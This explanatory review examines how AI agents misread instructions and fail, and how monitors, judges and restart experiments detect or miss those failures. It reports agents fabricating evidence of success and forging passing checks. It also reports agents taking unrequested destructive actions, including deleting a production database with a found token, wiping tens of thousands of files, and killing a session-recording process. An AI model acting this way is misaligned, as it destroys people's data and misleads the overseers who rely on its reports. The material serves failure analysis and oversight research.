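Yet anyone who knew what the owner wanted could have recognised the error at step 6. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of failure specification-relative, meaning that an observer can recognise it only by comparing the run with what was asked. An observer can recognise a self-revealing failure from the agent's behaviour alone, such as when an agent keeps retrying a blocked download.

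For a literal misreading, the comparison has to be with what the owner meant, since the deletion matches what the owner wrote.

### What a monitor caught

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor, a program that reads a run in progress, could catch failures in time. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor and gave it 2,659 partial records from 600 runs, half of which had failed. It had to determine whether each run had already passed lock-in, without seeing how the run ended. In one condition it got only the task's name, and in the other it also got the task's core requirements.

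Of the runs the monitor flagged as locked in, 82% were locked in (its precision). Its recall, the share of locked-in runs that it flagged, was much lower and depended on what task information it received.

| Failures | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements as well |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
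| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |

Giving the monitor the requirements helped little with environment errors, such as an outside service blocking the agent, because most of these are obvious without them. It made the biggest relative difference for ignored requirements, which a monitor with only the task name could hardly ever detect. Even with the requirements, the monitor missed more than two-thirds of the locked-in runs.

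The monitor was also late, flagging only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The wording of the question probably contributed, because a monitor asked whether a run *has* locked in should answer no beforehand, even if it has noticed a serious mistake. Asking whether the latest action looked wrong might have produced earlier warnings, but also more false ones.

The precision figure may also overstate how often the monitor's alarms would be right in practice, since half the runs in the test had failed. If only one run in ten failed and the monitor checked each run once, it would flag about 29 of the 100 failures in 1,000 runs. Its false-alarm rate on the early parts of successful runs was 2–3%, which would add 18 to 27 false alarms among the 900 successes, so only somewhat more than half of its alarms would be right.

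### When the monitor reads the same sentence

The monitor improved because the researchers gave it clear task requirements. The owner in the customer-list example wrote only one ambiguous sentence. If the monitor is given that sentence as its requirements, it may take "remove" to mean "delete from the database", just as the agent did, and approve the deletion. This is an inference from the results, because Zhao and colleagues did not test ambiguous instructions.

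Some older evidence makes the inference more plausible. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that received an ambiguous request to transfer money, made assumptions about the amount and the account, and sent the entire balance of $2,350. A second model correctly flagged the transfer, but the researchers had told it what kind of bad assumption to look for in that task. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) gives examples of a GPT-4o judge accepting an agent's mistaken account of its own work or overlooking a detail of the instruction. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could adopt the agent's misreading, even if the monitor would have read the instruction correctly by itself.

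However, a monitor that doesn't know the right reading may still be useful if it notices that the agent has made an important choice the instruction left open. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight recent models on this. In one part, they deleted key conditions from the description of a software project and asked each model which important behaviours of the finished program the description no longer covered. In another, they took real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, cut the record just before the objection, and asked the models which decisions the user should verify.

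On the real sessions, the models scored between about 0.26 and 0.52 for identifying the right decision, where 1 would be perfect. Scores were generally higher when the researchers first organised the record into linked groups of requests, actions and replies. So a monitor can sometimes identify the decision a user will object to before the user says anything. In the customer-list example, it could flag the deletion of 400 records for confirmation, however it interpreted "remove". But these scores are low for a safeguard that has to work overnight, and all the sessions were about Python programming, which usually provides more evidence than one sentence from a busy owner.

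### Early warnings and hard tasks

Some other monitors have much better published results. Researchers usually measure them by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and published scores are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that these scores can come largely from recognising hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and rates the second task as riskier gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.5 within either task, because it gives every attempt at that task the same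 score.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that read the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores were higher later in the run and for weaker agents. In the researchers' simulations, stopping runs early began to save computing costs overall only when monitors scored about 0.84 to 0.93. An owner worried about deleted records might accept more false alarms than one trying to save computing costs, but could still learn almost nothing from a monitor scoring 0.55 about whether the current run is going wrong.

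That comparison within a single task is the one that matters for detecting a misreading, because the owner has already chosen the instruction and needs to know how the agent interpreted it. A monitor trained to recognize that vague requests often fail could warn against starting the run, but that training would not help it distinguish a run that deletes the customers from one that only leaves them off the mailing list.

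Two projects have trained monitors for use during a run. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents one that decides at every step whether to let the agent continue or raise an alarm. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns warning patterns from past runs, often using only a final label of success or failure. Those labels could be wrong for runs that contain a misreading. If a firm labelled its past runs with checks like the one at step 58, it would train the monitor to treat deleting the 400 customers as a success.

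### What caused the decisive errors

The annotators also recorded why each decisive error happened. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings. In one run, the agent saw that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder in the right place and created it elsewhere. Another 14.9% of decisive errors came from specification neglect, in which the agent ignored or forgot an explicit requirement of the task.

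Neither category isolates literal misreadings. A literal misreading fits the words of the task, so it isn't specification neglect, which goes against them. Annotators would probably have filed most literal misreadings under false premises, as unchecked assumptions about the task. But that category also contains wrong beliefs about the machine, as in the `sudo` run, and would contain inferred-intent errors, so the 30.7% figure doesn't measure how common literal misreadings are. They may be rare in these runs, as in other benchmark runs, because the designers try to avoid ambiguous tasks.

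Zhao and colleagues group false premises and specification neglect with three smaller causes, such as misreading a command's output. In all five, the agent already had the information it needed or could have obtained it. These causes account for 57.9% of decisive errors, compared with 32.8% for missing knowledge or skill. The pattern held for every combination of model and agent program, though the share varied from 44% to 80%. An agent that misreads "remove" doesn't fit this description well, because it can find out that the 400 customers have standing payments but can't look up what the owner meant.

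### Signals that agents did not use

An error need not ruin a run. Among the 610 successful runs in the same dataset, 71% recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery took a median of 12. If an owner stopped every run at its first error, most of the successful ones would never finish.

Error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. These response rates presumably exclude runs without a signal, since only 74% of successful runs had one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, because failures are more common on hard tasks, where error messages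 may also be harder to interpret.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar neglect of evidence in their older runs. In 68 of 95 failures, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 cases, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent verifying a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem recurred in another form.

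An agent can also mistake an error message for source material. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use where a logging bug saved a web server's error page among the material for a news digest. The model read the error text as news and wrote an analysis of a crisis at the software company Hugging Face, and the system sent the analysis to its user as a routine report.

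These cases suggest that errors can persist even when they are visible. But the 92% figure is little reassurance about literal misreadings, because a misreading may not produce any signal for the agent to respond to. The customer-list agent, for example, never received an error message.

Only 18% of agents in failed runs gave up quickly after lock-in. In 24% of the failures, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these efforts used 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In another 28%, it mainly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, much as the customer-list agent does at step 58. Some agents also invented evidence of success, which is a particular problem for an owner who reads only the final report in the morning.

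## What a review after the run can find

By morning the owner of the customer list has a report of success and a full record of the run. Reviewing the run involves three tasks: noticing that the result is wrong, finding the step where the run went wrong, and finding the words that the agent misread. The owner can succeed at one and fail at the next. They could learn from an angry phone call that payments have stopped, but not know which of the 58 steps stopped them. They could also find the deletion at step 6 and still attribute it to a bug rather than a misreading.

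### Failed runs with clean endings

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when a run doesn't solve its task but its last step is labeled "correct". Someone who read only the end of such a run's record would see no sign of trouble. By their definition, 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs were silent. A figure caption in the same preprint gives 83.5%, with 70.7% for software engineering and 87.6% for computer use.

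Part of this result follows from the definition. In half of the failed software runs and 43% of the failed computer-use runs, the annotators marked no first mistake, so the last step automatically counts as correct. Without those runs, the silent share falls to about 41% for software engineering and 78% for computer use. The label also describes the last step, not the outcome. Submitting finished work can be a sensible last step even if the work is wrong, and an owner who looks at the work may see the problem at once.

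The owner could instead ask another model to read the whole record. Rahman and colleagues gave complete records to six leading models and asked them to judge whether each run contained a mistake. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. The best scores were between 70% and 88%, but these are less impressive when compared with what a rule that flags every run without reading any would score on the same data.

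| | Runs with a mistake | F1 from flagging every run (calculated) | Best judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 of 600 | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Computer use | 541 of 721 | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| Science | 38 of 102 | 54.3% | 80.0% |

On the software runs, five of the six judges had lower F1 scores than the rule. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, catching 82% of the failures but also flagging roughly 55% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the failures. F1 overstates the rule's usefulness, since no firm wants to investigate every run, but the judges still did a poor job of sorting good software runs from bad ones.

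### Tests that repeat the misreading

The customer-list agent tested its work at step 58, and the test passed. It counted the customers without an email address, which was a good measurement because the count depends on which reading of the instruction the agent followed. But the count it expected was wrong, because it came from the same reading that led to the deletion.

| What a reviewer could check | If the agent deleted the records | If it only left them off the mailing list |
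|---|---|---|
| Renewal notices sent | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Customers without an email address | 0 | 400 |
| All customer records | 8,600 | 9,000 |
| Standing payments cancelled | 400 | 0 |

Every check except the count of notices can reveal the misreading, if the reviewer has an expectation that didn't come from the agent. The last two are probably the most useful, since even a reviewer who hadn't seen the instruction would wonder why 400 customers had disappeared overnight.

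A separate checker is no better if it learns the task from the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe systems in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the user's question, or a different question. They recorded faulty verification in 44 failed runs, and six of those failures began with a corrupted handoff. A verifier that receives the altered question can correctly confirm that the team answered it, even though the user asked something else.

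### Invented evidence of success

Some reports of success are false. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent claimed to have results or to have finished, and backed the claim with fake evidence. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test.

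Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the fabrication started at or after lock-in, the step after which they saw no recovery. The median start was the lock-in step itself. They conclude that fabrication results from failure rather than causing it. A reviewer who finds an invented result has therefore probably found a late consequence, and still has to look earlier in the run for the error that led to it.

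Rerunning a test would expose a forged result, but the customer-list agent invented nothing, so rerunning its query at step 58 would return the same zero. An owner could audit the whole report for dishonesty, find every statement true and still not know that the customers were gone.

### Finding the step

Rahman and colleagues also asked their six judges to identify the step with the first mistake. On failed software runs, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human annotators 26.8% of the time. On computer-use runs, the best judge was GPT-5.5, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on only 7.2% of the software runs.

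An approximate answer may be enough for an owner. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the annotators' answer in 48.7% of the failed software runs, which would let a reviewer read seven steps instead of 58. But the judge also gives a step number in the other runs, and the reviewer can't tell from the number whether it is close.

Exact accuracy reached 63.2% on the science runs, where the failed runs averaged only about 12 steps. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to length. They say that errors also grow with length within each domain, but the preprint has a placeholder in place of the figure for that comparison.

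They then trained a small model, Scout, to do the job. The training data consisted of 1,904 runs with a human label on every step, plus another model's written explanations of those labels. A second round of training rewarded Scout for labelling steps as the annotators had. On a failed run, most of the reward depended on the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labelled incorrect. Because most steps are correct, it matters that a model that calls every step correct gets none of this part of the reward. Averaging the two shares would have given it half.

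According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, even on science runs, which were not in its training data. They also had it choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, success rose less, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

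That result is useful when an agent can do the work several times in separate copies of a project. The customer-list owner has only one live database. And if the agent reads "remove" as "delete" on every attempt, Scout has no good attempt to choose. Scout also learned from human labels, so it will probably miss what the annotators tend to miss.

### Errors near the start

A misreading usually happens early, when the agent first decides what the job is, and automatic diagnosis works worst at that stage. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) describes a tool for diagnosing failed coding runs. The tool starts from the failed test and guesses which phase of the work caused the failure. It then reads a shortened record that keeps tool output only where it contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "fail". It can open the hidden parts if needed.

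In 52.0% of 102 failed runs, which averaged about 52 steps each, the tool found the exact step that annotators had marked as the earliest decisive error. The best earlier methods did so in 30.4%. These figures aren't comparable with those for Rahman and colleagues' judges, because the runs differ and the tool was shown the failing test.

Its accuracy depended heavily on where the error was. It was right 54–57% of the time, depending on the model behind it, for errors in the middle of a run (35% to 65% of the way through), but only 19–26% of the time for errors in the first fifth. When it was wrong, it pointed to a step that was too late in 81% of cases, by 14.5 steps on average.

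Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an early error leaves no visible change from good work to bad, because all the later work builds on it. Some agents misunderstood the problem while planning, before they changed any code. In those cases, the tool tended to pick the later step where the plan first appeared in the code. Giving the tool a correct solution for comparison didn't help, and its exact accuracy fell slightly, to 49.0%. They suspect that the solution led the tool to focus on the code rather than the earlier planning.

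An owner who worked back from the symptom could make the same mistake with the customer list. The complaint would be about cancelled payments, and the sync at step 15 cancelled them. If the owner stopped there, they might spend the morning repairing a sync that had worked as designed.

### Restarting the run instead of reading it

All these scores measure agreement with annotators, who decide where a run went wrong by reading it. Shen and colleagues question whether reading can find the cause at all, and use an experiment instead. They define the prefix value V(h_t) as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from h_t, the history of its run up to step t, with the steps it has left:

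V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, remaining steps)

V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and falls to zero by the end of a failed run. The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). The drops in a failed run add up to the starting success rate, so a reviewer can assign each step a share of the loss. The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays below 15%.

To measure V, they rebuild the machine as it was at a given step. They start a fresh copy of the task's environment, rerun the recorded commands in order, and check after each one that the output and the files match the record. They save that state, give the agent the recorded conversation up to that point, and let it continue with a new random seed. They do this eight to 32 times and count how many attempts pass the task's tests. They dropped about a quarter of the runs because those wouldn't replay exactly.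 Each remaining run needed 331 restarts on average.

In one run, an agent tried to repair Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The agent succeeded in nine of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The search changed nothing on the machine, and a reviewer reading the record would have had little reason to examine it closely.

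Shen and colleagues then gave 47 failed runs to four judges, with the same instructions that Rahman and colleagues had used. The judges labelled a step as the first mistake 162 times, but in 107 of those cases (66%) the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop. They named the step with the largest drop in only seven of 188 answers. Many labels came too early, at steps that looked wrong but did little harm, while 43 came after the point of no return.

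The newer judges GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra still each marked a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at the best measured point would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the point a judge labeled would lower it by three to eight percentage points.

### What a missing drop means

The 66% figure is less exact than it looks. The researchers tested most labelled steps with 16 restarts on each side. With samples that small, a true fall from 40% to 30% would show up as no drop about one time in three, and chance can also produce an apparent drop where there is none. The judges also often chose the same steps, so the 162 labels cover only 95 different ones. A more reliable result is that only four of the 95 showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more.

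A harmful step may also cause little or no drop in V, because V measures a step against what the same agent usually does. Suppose one agent misreads "remove" in one attempt out of ten, another misreads it in 19 out of 20, and both succeed whenever they read it correctly. Deleting the customers lowers the first agent's chance of success from 90% to zero and the second's from 5% to zero. The damage is the same, but the second agent's curve barely drops. Shen and colleagues also took failed runs only from tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes any misreading that an agent makes nearly every time.

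The evidence is narrow, as the first agent's failed runs came from 21 software repair tasks. A second, weaker agent gave a similar result, with no drop in the chance of success at 63% of the labels, but both agents used Qwen models and the same agent program. Even restarting the runs often doesn't reveal a single decisive step, because in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success declined gradually over many steps.

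### Studies that rely on labels

The challenge also applies to human step labels, which supply much of what researchers know about failed runs. Shen and colleagues had one person label 40 of the runs, and that person flagged only one of the ten successful runs, far fewer than the newest judges did. But of the ten human labels that the researchers could check against restarts, five showed no drop. With so few labels, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, so this is a reason to treat the earlier studies with caution, not to discard them.

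Rahman and colleagues counted a mistake even if the agent recovered from it, so the absence of a drop doesn't make the label wrong. The decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues marked are more open to doubt, because calling an error "decisive" is a claim about cause. The restarts support their finding that runs go wrong early, but not the exact step numbers, which rest on the annotators' judgement.

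Wang, Xie and Huo offer some evidence in favour of human labels. In 30 of their runs, they replaced the step that annotators had marked with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This shows that the marked steps were good places to intervene, but not that they were the only ones. A correction that supplies the right diagnosis might rescue a run at many other points, and they didn't report trying any. The result is also compatible with the missing drops, because correcting the word "remove" would rescue the agent that nearly always misreads it, even though its curve barely moves at the deletion.

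Labels can also miss faults outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw text of a public collection of failed runs and found 25 in which a content filter had blocked the coordinating agent, after which the program running the agents printed a final answer that none of them had written. The people who labeled the collection had blamed another agent for 21 of those failures. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but a reviewer who trusted the label would not learn where the final answer came from.

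### Contrary evidence in the record

A reviewer doesn't always need to find the exact step, because the record may contain evidence that the agent's belief was false. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. For each run, they recorded the origin of the failure (the earliest fault that led to it), how the error spread, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded.

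Evidence contradicting the error appeared in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the agents had this evidence in front of them but never mentioned it. In 32 runs, it was already there when the error occurred, much as the 400 customers' standing payments were on file before the agent deleted them.

This is fairly encouraging for a review in the morning, since the evidence is still in the record and the reviewer has more time than the agent took. But Claude, a language model, made all the annotations, and no one measured whether human readers would agree with them. In 88 of the runs, people had also marked steps, and the origins Claude marked were within one step of theirs in 59%. That comparison does little to validate the evidence figures. An annotator who knows that a run failed will also find warning signs more easily than an owner who has been told it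 succeeded.

Most of these errors were wrong decisions or invented facts, and only four of the 95 began with a defective brief. A web page can plainly contradict an invented fact, but the standing payments only make one reading of "remove" less likely. A reviewer who read the word the same way the agent did might overlook the payments too.

### Finding the words

Reviewers in these studies were not asked to name a misread phrase. Wang, Xie and Huo came closest by checking whether their tool's explanation of a failure matched the annotators', which it did in 52.9% of cases. Their guidelines include an example of a misreading, in which an agent treats a bug report as a request for a new function.

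But their data leaves out the cases that matter most here. They began with 500 candidate runs and removed 88 because the task description was ambiguous. They removed another 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description never mentioned, so an agent could have followed every word and still failed. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark that needs one agreed answer per run, but they mean that the tool's accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles a sentence with two defensible readings.

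Once someone suspects the wording, a literal error is probably easier to trace than a wrong guess, though this conclusion is based on how a reviewer would trace each error, not on measurements. A literal misreading fits the words of the instruction, so the reviewer can look for the words that would permit an unwanted change. In the owner's 14-word sentence, only "remove" could permit a deletion. If the agent had instead deleted the records because it guessed that the owner wanted a tidier database, the reviewer would need the agent's reasoning, which some agent programs don't expose.

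That advantage shrinks as the text grows. The task descriptions in Wang, Xie and Huo's data average more than 8,000 characters, and an agent may also be working from standing instructions, project files and its own plan. When one agent has passed work to another, the reviewer may also need to check the instruction the first agent received.

A reviewer who suspects a misreading can also blame the wrong phrase. To someone who knows that 400 records are gone, the word "remove" in the instructions looks like the cause, even if the agent understood it correctly and a faulty script deleted them. The owner would then reword the instruction instead of fixing the script, which would delete the records again the next night.

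A variation on the restart method could separate these explanations. The owner could run the original sentence eight times and the reworded one eight times on a test copy of the database. If the agent deletes customers in most of the first set and none of the second, the wording made the difference. If it deletes them equally often in both, the fault is probably elsewhere. Shen and colleagues varied the point from which the agent continued, not the instruction, so this use of their method is untested. It would take 16 runs instead of several hundred restarts, but nobody has a reason to run the test until a customer complains or the owner counts the records.

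## Effects on outside systems that cannot be undone

Suppose the owner of the customer list counts the records in the morning and finds 400 missing. How much they can repair depends on what each action changed and who controls it.

### Three kinds of effect

An effect is restorable if someone can use a saved copy to return things to how they were, as with a deleted file that has a backup. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can make up for the harm. For example, a firm can refund a wrong charge or publish a correction to a wrong announcement, although some readers will miss the correction. Other effects are neither restorable nor compensable, such as when an agent emails one customer's medical details to another. The firm can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient has already read it.

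| Step | Effect | Kind | What may remain after the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Deletion of 400 records | Restorable from the backup | Loss of any changes made since the backup |
| 15 | Cancellation of 400 standing payments | Compensable, if the customers cooperate | Missed payments, and customers who never renew |
| 30 | Delivery of 8,600 renewal notices | Not restorable, but harmless | Nothing, because the notices were correct |
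| 58 | False report of success | Compensable with a corrected report | Decisions the owner made after reading it |

Even the effect that can be undone takes some care to repair. If the firm replaces the whole database with last night's backup, it loses every order that has arrived since. Copying back only the 400 missing records avoids this, but someone has to work out which records they were.

The payments are harder to restore because the customers have to renew them. Some of the 400 will leave instead, and the firm can't win them back or be compensated for losing them.

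The mailing at step 30 was the hardest action for the firm to reverse, and it did no harm. A rule that stopped the agent before any irreversible action would have blocked the mailing, which was half the job, but allowed the deletion because there was a backup.

### What a saved state leaves out

Programs that run agents often save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's files and conversation at a given moment. If the computer crashes, the program loads the latest checkpoint and the agent continues from there. This works for anything the program stores itself. But when an agent sends an email, a copy goes to the recipient's mail server, and loading an old checkpoint doesn't affect it. A payment likewise remains in the bank's records. After the reload, the agent's conversation may contain no trace of the email or the payment.

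A saved state can be incomplete even on the agent's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an undo feature that tracks changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. According to the Turkish newspaper report *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* in Türkiye Gazetesi, the product's documentation says the feature doesn't cover files the agent deletes, moves or copies with shell commands.

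A gap between the saved state and the outside world can also make a resumed agent repeat actions. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint after every step, and the computer crashes during step 30, when 5,000 of the 8,600 notices have gone out. The agent resumes from the step 29 checkpoint and starts the mailing from the beginning, so 5,000 customers get the notice twice. The same kind of crash while charging customers could bill them twice, which would be worse than a duplicate notice.

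Saving more often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the program records each email after sending it, a crash between the two steps leads to one duplicate. If it records the email first, a crash between the steps means one customer gets nothing. Neither order is safe, because sending and recording happen on different systems and a crash can always come between them.

Engineers usually prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice by attaching a unique identifier to each request, but this works only if the receiving system ignores a second request with the same identifier. The request is then idempotent, meaning that making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Some actions are idempotent without an identifier. For example, setting a customer's discount to 10% twice leaves it at 10%, whereas adding 10% twice does not.

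An agent that retries a request may not repeat it exactly. The language model may word the email differently, change the amount or generate a new identifier, and the receiving system would then treat the request as new. It is safer for the surrounding program to build the identifier from facts that stay the same, such as the customer number and the name of the mailing.

Deleting the 400 records is idempotent, but that doesn't help an owner who restores the records and then resumes the agent. If the checkpoint contains the agent's misreading as a step in its plan, "Delete customers with no email address", the agent will delete the records again.

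Researchers can avoid these effects by giving each attempt a fresh copy of the environment. Shen and colleagues could restart agents hundreds of times per failed run because the attempts affected nothing outside those copies. With a live mail server, every restart from before step 30 could send the renewal notices again.

### Unsafe actions in recorded runs

Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for harmful actions, including runs that had solved their tasks. They used a keyword scan to find candidates, then had a language model read each full run and record whether the action was necessary, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

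The audit used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and flagged 65 unsafe actions. The judge classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible, and it found that agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk. The most common types were file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and destroyed databases (13).

In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Another agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. A third killed the process recording its session, and that run was also scored as solved. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when agents were trying to free resources to continue.

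Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (about 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. That share is low, but someone who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed all of these actions.

Checking each step for mistakes would also have missed many of the 65 cases, since human annotators had labelled the step "correct" in 54% of them. The labels record whether a step leads away from solving the task, and a step can destroy something valuable without doing that.

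The audit may also have missed some actions, since the judge considered only the candidates that the keyword scan found. Rahman and colleagues say that a scan using text patterns alone would miss 77% of the flagged actions, but they don't explain how that scan differs from the one that found the candidates. The count therefore can't show how many unsafe actions the whole collection contains.

It also isn't a rate for deployed agents. The runs were benchmark tasks, mostly at a command line in a sealed environment and mostly with models from 2025. Agents in these runs could easily delete files but had few chances to pay a supplier or write to a customer, so the audit provides little evidence about harm from payments or messages. Deployed agents may do more harm because they have wider access, or less because newer models and better controls prevent it.

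None of the 65 actions is identified as a literal misreading, but an audit of this kind could easily miss one because it checks whether each action was necessary for the task. A judge that took "remove" to mean "delete from the database" would rate the deletion at step 6 as necessary.

### The PocketOS database

The judge also had to decide from the record alone whether an effect could be reversed. An incident in April 2026 shows that this can be hard to determine even for the person who lost the data.

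PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

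Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. When he asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That explanation fits the events, but what an agent says after being accused is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent went beyond its instructions. It would have been a literal misreading if the agent had misread a request to clean up old data, but neither account mentions such a request.

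In its explanation, the agent quoted a standing instruction against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so a strictly literal reader could say the agent hadn't broken that rule. The agent read the rule more broadly and said it had broken it. Nothing suggests that the narrow wording led the agent to think the deletion was allowed, but an agent that read instructions literally and had only this rule would have had no reason to stop.

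Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching the agent. He noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the volume's backups had disappeared with it, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

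The deletion could be undone, and PocketOS had its data back by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab says the customer recovered everything. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

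The database could therefore have been restored all along, although Crane had good reason to think otherwise. The billing mismatch could be offset with some tedious bookkeeping, but nobody could undo the rental firms' loss of a Saturday morning. The recovery took half an hour, and most of the harm happened while Crane was waiting for someone who could do it.

A judge reading the record of the agent's run would probably have marked the deletion irreversible, as the agent did in its explanation. Some of the actions that Rahman and colleagues' judge marked irreversible might similarly have been recoverable on a real system with offsite copies. A judge could also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a backup exists when it doesn't.

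### The 48,218 files

In September 2026 a software developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. The post is no longer online, and the press reports are based on one person's unverified account.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer was using the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. He told it to copy the files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, a type of Windows folder that points to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned out the old environment, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what it found through them.

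The cleanup removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be removed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the cleanup took 103 seconds.

The agent was instructed to leave the originals alone, but it deleted them. It seems to have understood what the developer wanted and been wrong about what was in the folder, so this wasn't a literal misreading either.

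It is unclear whether the developer was watching. He learned of the loss from the agent, which told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The message was very plain, the opposite of what the customer-list agent wrote after step 58, but it came after the deletion had finished.

The agent had also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, which should have protected the developer's work. Git could still list thousands of filenames but no longer had the contents or history needed to rebuild the files. Reddit users criticised him for not keeping a copy on another machine and suggested file-recovery software or Windows' own saved copies. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* reports that there was no firm information on how many files he could get back, so he may not have been able to correct the error even though it was visible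 almost at once.

### A television season and a disputed agent

A third widely reported case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, repeated the claim but noted that nobody had reported what the agent was meant to do there. The broadcaster, TV4, had already blamed "the human factor" after an investigation.

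Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found that human error caused the loss and no AI was involved. TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders can't check the finding, but the claim that an agent was responsible rests on unnamed sources. No public record gives an instruction, an agent's reading of it or the name of anyone monitoring the agent. The reports don't establish how staff discovered the loss. The incident should not be counted as a literal misreading, and probably not as an agent failure of any kind.

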